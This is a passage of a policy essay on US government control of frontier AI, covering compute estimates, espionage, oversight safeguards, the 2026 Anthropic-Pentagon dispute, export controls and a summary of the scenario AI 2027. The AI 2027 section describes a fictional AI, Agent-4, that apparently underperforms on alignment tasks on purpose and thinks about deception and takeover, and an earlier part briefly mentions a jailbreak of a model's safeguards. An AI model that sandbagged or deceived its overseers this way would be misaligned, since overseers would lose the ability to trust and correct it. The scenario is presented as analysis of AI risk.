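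The DX rating alone would have a smaller effect. Suppliers would have to fill the government project's orders first, but private laboratories could still buy whatever was left. The laboratories would have to stop only if the project ordered nearly everything suppliers could deliver, or if the government decided who could have any compute.

Such a decision would very probably be challenged in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who took control of compute under the Defense Production Act would have a statute to cite, but judges might doubt that Congress meant the act to close down an entire line of private research. The act also has limited reach abroad. A factory in Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips, and a US government monopoly on American data centres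 would not stop anyone in China from training a model.

### How large the project could get

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates what a government could do if it pooled the country's AI compute and spent as large a share of the economy on it as on earlier national projects. The paper neither recommends nor predicts such a project. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American economic output at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget reached 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion.

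They assumed that the government would spend the larger amount every year for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and that each year's money would buy 30% more computing power per dollar than the last. All the chips would then work on a single training run for 100 days. They would achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, and lower-precision arithmetic would double the number of calculations. With FLOP as the unit for one basic calculation, the sum is:

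0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho checked this against the sales of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. If sales kept growing at the same rate, the United States would have the equivalent of about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A 100-day run using all of them would take about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho's final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run when they wrote. Epoch had previously considered whether ordinary growth could reach this scale by 2030, so Berg and Ho estimated that the programme would reach it about two years sooner.

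Their figures also imply that a data centre of the size Aschenbrenner expected by about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than he had calculated.

Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. They thought the government could find this much because energy companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to move its orders forward, as it did more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

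This may be too optimistic. Berg and Ho seem to have assumed that chips working at 40% of their theoretical speed would use only 40% of their maximum power, but in a real training run they use considerably more. At full power the project would need more than 18 gigawatts, about twice the planned gas capacity, so electricity could limit it after all.

Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without any government project. That is nearly as much as an Apollo-sized programme would cost, and almost twice as much as a Manhattan-sized one. By July 2026, according to Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion. Revenue is not the same as spending on chips, but private companies don't need the state to raise sums on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

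A government could contribute by consolidating the country's compute. Berg and Ho calculated that putting it under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have, and would bring progress forward by about a year even without much other help. The gain would be smaller if one company already controlled a large share of the compute. A government that added its own money without pooling private data centres might mainly bid up the price of chips.

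More compute would not necessarily bring AGI two years sooner either. Developers have to run experiments at intermediate sizes before they risk an enormous training run, and these take time however much money is available. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required more work than expected. They also warn that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt the government to start the project, could cut off the supply of chips.

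### The espionage case

If private companies can raise the money themselves, security is a better reason for the government to intervene. *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, makes the security case in detail. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

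Company insiders had told the Harrises in an earlier investigation that foreign states regularly stole model weights. One researcher repeated a joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. The Harrises also cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a Chinese hacking group that sent fraudulent emails to OpenAI employees.

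The Harrises argue that the United States has no real lead until it secures the laboratories. American intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies, so Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does. In the scenario that worries the Harrises most, an American company comes close to superintelligence, China steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and Chinese agents then sabotage the American effort while Chinese companies complete theirs. The Harrises want any national project to have a new data centre, with security designed in from the start.

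Outsiders can't easily check the strongest claims, because many of the sources are anonymous and the published report has passages blacked out. The public cases show that Chinese spies want American AI secrets and have obtained some, but not that they have copied the weights of every leading model. However, companies have little reason to publicise such a theft and might not notice it, so the lack of public proof is not very reassuring.

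The Harrises believe that most executives underestimate how effective foreign spies can be. A former OpenAI researcher they quote guesses instead that OpenAI's leaders understand the danger but don't care, because better security would slow them down in the race and the government would at most punish them lightly. If so, large fines or compulsory security standards might change their behaviour without a state project.

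A state project would also inherit many of the same weaknesses. The Harrises acknowledge that American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which could be used for spying or sabotage, and that replacing these suppliers would take years. They consider insiders a serious risk because many researchers at the leading laboratories are Chinese nationals, but if the project excluded them, it would lose some of its best people. Government secrecy does not guarantee success either. The Manhattan Project had armed guards and strict rules about who could know what, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

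The security argument therefore justifies government help for AI companies more clearly than government control of them. Intelligence agencies could test companies' defences, vet staff and warn of attacks while the companies kept ownership and control of their models. The guidance that Congress ordered in 2025 is a small step in this direction. A central project becomes more attractive if companies refuse to slow down for security, or if protecting several laboratories to a military standard proves too difficult.

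### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven safeguards aimed at making a centralised US AGI project less dangerous if it happens. She takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development.

| Safeguard | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report regularly, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. |
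| Pause protocols | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. |
| Board oversight | A civilian board of technical experts can forbid the project to train a model or use it internally. |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that staff follow the safety rules, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe. |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rival projects and plan for stolen weights, military threats and attempts to seize power from inside. |
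| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research. |

Several of these ideas come from other dangerous or complicated work. Toyota's production workers can pull a cord to stop the line if they see a problem. Since 1959, American agencies have had a special channel for urgent warnings to the president, which in its first year cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees challenge a safety decision before a three-person panel, ideally from outside their own chain of command.

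The AGI board would have more power than the Manhattan Project's scientists had. A panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and the committee could ignore them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority to block a training run. Before each major stage, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe enough, and the board could approve it only by a supermajority. The president could also order an immediate halt.

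Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for systems much more capable than today's. If the board applied the rule strictly, it would probably have to stop the project, perhaps for a long time. Pausing would be easier for a single project than for competing companies in one respect, since no domestic rival could overtake it. But the pressure from China would remain, and it would be especially hard to resist in a programme that Congress had created for "racing to" AGI. She wants the project's leaders to be willing to abandon the race and negotiate with their rivals if they cannot develop AGI safely.

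She also wants them to decide in advance what they would do if they won. Their plan should be non-violent, preserve other countries' sovereignty and avoid provoking an attack. She concedes that such a plan may be impossible, in which case she would prefer diplomacy. Her proposal tries to answer Gwern's question, which the commission left open.

The proposal is less complete on democracy at home. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful, and leaves decisions about how to use the AI to the rest of the government. The board could therefore stop the president from running an unsafe model, but it would have no clear power to stop the president from using a safe one against political opponents. She says the danger of concentrated power deserves serious attention but is outside the scope of her work. Her plan would also need Congress, the courts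 or the AI's own obedience to the law to check the orders that officials give the AI.

### Apollo and the Genesis Mission

Kuiken described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as the same kind of undertaking, because private contractors did much of the work in both. They were very different politically, since the army ran the Manhattan Project in secret, while NASA, a civilian agency, ran Apollo in public and Congress debated its budget openly. Obsolete quotes an observer who found it telling that the commission had chosen the wartime comparison.

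An AI programme on the Apollo model could openly fund data centres, electricity and research while companies kept control of their models. Voters and allies could see what it was doing, and it would be harder for a president to turn it into a private source of power. Rivals could see it too, so it would do little to prevent espionage and would be unlikely to give the United States a monopoly. It would also lack an endpoint as clear as a moon landing, since researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists.

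The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is the closest thing to either model so far. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with an order that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". However, the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes a programme to use AI in science. The department must connect government supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in a single secure platform. Researchers will use it to train specialised scientific models and work on at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing.

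The Genesis Mission order doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, merge any companies or restrict private training. It also provides no new money, since the work depends on whatever funds Congress makes available. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) states that the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research.

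The department's language has since become grander. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described a portfolio of 297 first-year projects as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported $159 million in new project awards and $96 million for early-career researchers. Together these are about 0.2 per cent of the $122 billion a year that would match the Manhattan Project's peak. These sums are only part of the mission's budget, and the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) also counts billions of dollars in public-private partnerships.

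Genesis therefore differs from the project the commission recommended. It gives the energy secretary a scientific platform, but the companies that build the frontier models still decide whose instructions those models follow. A later government could build on it, since the order also requires secure computing, vetting of users and agreements to share models with companies. For now, Genesis has trouble paying for its existing work. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Genesis's director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more money. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

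## How Washington gained control over AI releases in 2026

At the start of 2026, an American AI company could release a model without asking Washington. By mid-July, the US government had taken one company's best models off the market for almost three weeks and decided when another could launch its own. Congress had passed no law giving officials this role, and they relied instead on military purchasing rules, export controls and requests that companies were afraid to refuse.

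### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

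Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. Hegseth would not let a supplier veto military decisions, and in January he had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use.

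On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Amodei, then gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either treat the company as a danger to national security, labeling it a supply chain risk and shutting it out of government work, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

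Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. He relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He later added that Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to the restrictions. Yet the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

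According to Lin, Anthropic had no technical means of doing what Michael feared, because once Claude was running on the department's systems, the company could not see what users asked, change the model or switch it off. Its two restrictions were only promises in a contract. The real disagreement was over whether a supplier should be able to set any rules for the military.

### Mythos and the executive order

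On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would release its new model, Mythos, only to selected organisations, for use in cybersecurity. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that banks and hospitals could use such a model to find and fix flaws in their software, but that attackers could use it to freeze payments or shut hospitals down.

The government now wanted help from Anthropic, which it had just blacklisted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. His concerns persuaded White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles to help reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and according to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use the model.

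Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but postponed it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that he did so after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Sacks dropped his opposition when officials cut this to 30, and Trump signed the revised order on 2 June.

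The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), works in three steps. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with anyone else. Finally, the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Officials had until 1 August to design the details (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

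The order calls this framework voluntary and states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the 30 days end with release to the trusted partners, not the public. The order doesn't define these partners or limit how long they can have exclusive access, so the government and a willing company could restrict a model to a few partners indefinitely.

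### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company turned both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

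The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, which consisted largely of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about Anthropic's safety, and the Brennan Center thinks a warning from another company probably prompted the order. The classified tests that Trump had ordered ten days earlier did not yet exist.

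Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not come from such a process. Both models returned on 1 July.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Export controls normally keep goods such as advanced chips from particular countries. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

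### Foreign users and allied governments

Anthropic's account of the letter mentions no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its British staff still counted as foreign nationals. Businesses around the world lost access to the models without warning because of a decision their governments had no part in.

G7 leaders met in France a few days later with the heads of several AI companies. Axios reported much talk of "tech sovereignty", the idea that countries should not have to rely on American firms. But the leaders knew that home-grown AI alone would not be enough. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had signed the letter, held meetings at the summit about expanding access to advanced models. An OpenAI executive raised the possibility of a global forum on AI standards.

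The order also undermined a programme that Trump had created in 2025 to sell packages of American chips, data centres and models to friendly countries. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the government's willingness to abruptly withdraw the best models showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, wrote from India that Washington had shaped the release of two of the world's most powerful models within weeks of creating a supposedly voluntary system.

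RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. The nineteen-day episode was too short to test this, since few governments could have changed suppliers in that time. It may have more effect on their next contracts.

### From one company to the industry

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned to release them to everyone. It agreed to wait after talks with two White House offices, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it.

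Until then, it was possible that the administration was only punishing Anthropic. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concluded from OpenAI's case that the whole industry faced the same treatment. On 8 July the administration allowed a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

Officials reportedly finished the framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Several senators wrote to ask what was in it.

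The "Super Intelligence Force", the task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, followed in October. The name refers to AI in general, which Trump has been trying to rebrand as "super intelligence". The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

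### Why the companies complied

Only two of the government's main actions rested on a specific legal power that could bind a company.

| Action | Legal power | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic, 3 March | Two laws on supply chain risks | No, but it could sue |
| Review of models before release, 2 June | The order names no statute | Yes |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export controls | No, but it could sue |
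| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | None, since this was a request | Yes |

Anthropic obeyed the June letter because companies that break export controls risk civil and criminal penalties. OpenAI had no such obligation, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic twice in four months. The Brennan Center notes that developers who release a model without government approval could face legal and financial retaliation. The government can use an export-control letter to make a voluntary request binding within an afternoon.

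Delay is also very expensive, because developers earn back much of the cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up (Ball, quoted in Willison, 2026). A lawsuit can easily take longer than that. Anthropic sued over its blacklisting in March and waited until late August for a final judgment from the trial court. A company that expects approval within two weeks has little reason to sue, even if it would probably win.

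The James Madison Institute draws a more worrying conclusion from the same facts. If a company needs only approval to start earning revenue from a model, officials can ask for concessions that have nothing to do with hacking. They could start with reasonable safety conditions and later demand changes to what the model may say.

Large companies may also benefit. Just Security's analysis argues that leading firms can use the arrangement to become "trusted partners", help write the rules and keep smaller competitors out. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own proposals for governing frontier AI, and one of its executives said it would push for mandatory evaluations. One law firm urged its clients to position themselves for trusted-partner status. This helps explain why the industry was fairly quiet in early June, but OpenAI's complaints about the GPT-5.6 delay suggest that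 the company got more oversight than it wanted.

Companies also had to guess who was in charge. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, although the executive order gave his department only a consultative role. Bessent received the complaint that preceded the letter, although he didn't oversee AI testing. He was also in a dispute with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. With few published rules, the government's treatment of a company could depend on the company's relations with particular officials.

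### What the courts have decided

Hegseth based the blacklisting on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond. The law that Hegseth cited concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order every defence contractor to boycott Anthropic.

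Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's policies, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the armed forces not to buy from Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes parts for them should be barred from using Claude in its accounts department.

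The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, because only that court can hear challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) recounts that the judges thought one company's financial losses mattered less than the military's freedom to choose its AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by a majority.

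The judges disagreed about whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intentions. The 2018 act refers to people who sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean only skilfully control, so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant deceptive acts by hostile parties, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier blacklisted.

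On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both lawsuits concern what the government buys and from whom. Neither settles whether the Commerce Department can withdraw a commercial model from the market, which matters more for control over releases. Judges also cannot easily review a request when the company that received it has chosen to comply.

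### The argument over state control

Officials mainly appeal to democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Aschenbrenner gives a similar reason for a government project. The argument is stronger for military operations, which the president has always commanded, than for deciding when the public can use a chatbot. For the June measures, officials instead cited national security and the danger of cyberattacks.

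The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that one person can now decide in secret who gets the most powerful AI. The president could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

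The centre presents both examples as hypothetical. Early access would also be a smaller advantage than cutting the opposition off from AI altogether, since Democrats could still use older models. But if each generation were much more capable than the last, a few weeks' head start near the end of a campaign could matter a great deal. The centre wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

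Free-market groups oppose government control of AI. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that officials who co-own AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He makes the same objection to full nationalisation and to softer versions, such as government stakes or profit-sharing. By June, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and senior Trump officials had held early talks with companies about acquiring shares.

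The Cato Institute (2026) argues that the two plans converge on state control and that Sanders's would probably violate the constitutional ban on taking private property without just compensation. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulations. He wrote four days before the export-control letter. The letter gave the government considerable control without giving it any shares, so a ban on government ownership would not have prevented it.

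Spencer Ackerman goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which calls for the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. The piece clarifies an earlier column that many readers had mistaken for a proposal to bail the companies out. Ackerman distrusts the few executives who control AI and considers their power a question of sovereignty, which he says the public has to win. The constitutional objection to Sanders's plan would apply even more strongly to confiscation. Confiscation would also give the executive branch, whose secrecy alarms the Center for American Progress, control of the models unless Congress put somebody else in charge.

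OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to sell shares to the public in June, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the companies' founders promised to put humanity first but gave in to the same market incentives as everyone else, and that the government should take the companies over if investors turn them down. The government could then buy them cheaply, but the investors' rejection would also give it reason to doubt their value.

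According to a column quoted by New Savanna (2026), conflict between companies and governments over AI is almost unavoidable because the technology offers so much power. That conflict could lead to "nationalization in all but name" or to something close to a corporate takeover of the state.

### What still limits the government

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that Washington can push the companies very far without harming itself. In a June column quoted by Cafe Hayek's *Some Links* (2026), he warned that if the United States blocked exports of AI models, some countries would delay using AI and others would "lean toward China". Cowen disclosed that he sits on an advisory board at Anthropic. Ball similarly argues that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies that officials approve. A government that cut off foreign customers for long would have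 to replace their spending or accept slower progress.

TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that Cowen argued in March that the state also lacks the organisational capacity to run AI development. Events since then have supported him. The administration has cut the staff of its main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third, and several of the White House's AI specialists left or said they were leaving in the first half of the year.

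Companies employ the people the government lacks, but those people can resign. A president who seized a laboratory would get its data centres and model weights, but its researchers might join a competitor or stop working. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival. Many of the people who build frontier models are foreign nationals, whom the June letter barred from using Fable. If enough researchers left, competitors would overtake the government's model within months.

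Automated research could remove the limit that staff impose by threatening to resign. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a government that holds the weights and enough compute can put thousands of copies to work on the next model, and whether the staff stay matters much less. Aschenbrenner raises this worry about chief executives, but it also applies to a state that seizes a company. Taking over a laboratory would bring the most power at this stage, when the threat to resign would do little to prevent it.

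The reply depends on how complete the automation is. AI agents already do much of the engineering, but people still direct the research and check the results. A government would probably need at least a small group of willing experts to run the machines and notice if they weren't following its instructions. It might also find out only after staff resigned that the AI could not yet replace them. Staff who wanted to prevent a takeover would therefore have more influence now than later.

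Foreign customers would also matter less to a state willing to pay for the computing itself. The threat of resignations did little to stop Washington in 2026, because government approval of releases leaves researchers in their jobs.

### From permission to command

The government can now influence when a commercial model comes out and who gets it first, but the model still follows the rules its developer gave it. Thirty days of early access is also a small lead, given that the best Chinese open models are only some months behind.

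The government comes closer to commanding military systems. Officials direct a model that runs on the Pentagon's computers under an "all lawful uses" contract, and if it works as Claude did there, its maker can't see or stop their instructions. The only outside limit is the law, which the officials' own lawyers usually interpret first. But that copy of the model doesn't improve, and only the companies can currently train a frontier model to replace it.

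To command a superintelligence, a government would need control over its training, when the developer decides whose instructions the model puts first. Officials could seek that control by approving a model's release only if the developer changed whose instructions it puts first, which wouldn't require buying a company or building a laboratory. Nobody has reported such a condition, but the administration has kept the framework secret, so the public would have no reliable way to find out if it contained one.

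## AI 2027: an American committee commands the first superintelligence

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group, published *AI 2027*, a fictional history of the years up to 2030. In one of its two endings, called "slowdown", a committee of American executives and officials commands an obedient superintelligence, China's government falls, and the United States comes to control a world government. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance.

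Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after a public falling-out. In 2021 he had written a forecast of the years to 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that it could pass for a slightly garbled history of what happened. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean.

The five writers started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the story and started again, many times. They also interviewed experts, extrapolated from existing trends and ran tabletop exercises.

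AI 2027 has two endings. The team wrote the "race" ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, and in it AI kills almost everyone. For the "slowdown" ending, they went back to a decision in October 2027 and looked for the most likely path from there on which people stayed in control. That ending is therefore a conditional forecast, and two appendices explain that it isn't a recommendation. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they disagree with many of the choices their characters make and consider the ending's assumptions about alignment optimistic.

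In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that a vaguer story would have been more likely to come true, but that working through specific details is useful even when a particular detail is improbable. For example, the writers chose the legal form of the Pentagon's contract with the leading AI company only to be concrete.

### From contract to committee

AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. Late in 2026 the Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain for hacking, data analysis and research. By January 2027 only about 200 of the company's researchers and 50 officials are supposed to know what its newest model can do. Chinese spies who have infiltrated the company also know. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because nobody else could stop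 the company, since Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little.

In February a staff memo gives the president a range of options that includes fully nationalising OpenBrain. His advisers from the technology industry warn that this would destroy what makes the company valuable, so he only adds security requirements to its government contract. China then steals the model's weights, and the White House responds by adding military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. By May everyone who works on the models needs a security clearance. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions. So do some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because officials fear they will talk to the press. By August the government is wiretapping the staff.

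Each of these steps addresses a real security problem, and none requires state ownership. Together they are close to the soft nationalisation that Cheng and Katzke predicted. They also remove many of the people who might have objected to what comes later.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research and runs as 300,000 copies. Researchers add random noise to some of the copies, which should make them worse at everything. Instead, these copies get better at certain alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do them badly on purpose. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The researchers write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the New York Times.

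The public is furious, and a fifth of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House worries that the AI is out of control, that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and that people are losing their jobs. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, in which several government employees join the company's leaders in managing the company. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest.

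The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. In the slowdown ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead it to vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Two members switching sides changes the ending from human extinction to American world government. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the people making this choice stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

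### The compute deal

The slowdown eliminates OpenBrain's lead. Agent-4 made AI research 70 times faster, but its replacement, Safer-1, makes it only 20 times faster. Safer-1 is less capable because it reasons in plain English so that people can check its thinking. By December 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of about equal ability.

In August the president's staff draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing American companies. In November, to protect America's position, he uses the act to make the five companies trailing OpenBrain shut down their AGI projects and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. Their leaders could have fought this in court, as the steel companies did when Truman seized their mills, but they accept token payments because the president offers them a place in the merged project.

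| Share of the world's AI compute | OpenBrain | DeepCent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| After the deal | 50% | 10% | 5 to 1 |

The deal raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50% without adding any chips. American companies already had 70% between them, seven times China's share, but they were using it to compete with one another. The 20% that OpenBrain doesn't get is in small clusters or does critical work that the government doesn't want to interrupt. OpenBrain's compute grows to two and a half times its previous level, less than the four- to fivefold increase that Berg and Ho estimated for a real project, because OpenBrain starts with more than a quarter of the American total.

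DeepCent could keep up at 2 to 1 if its methods were twice as efficient as OpenBrain's, but at 5 to 1 they would have to be five times as efficient. Chinese companies have sometimes made up for a shortage of chips with clever engineering, but by this point AIs are doing all the research in both countries, so DeepCent can't count on having better researchers.

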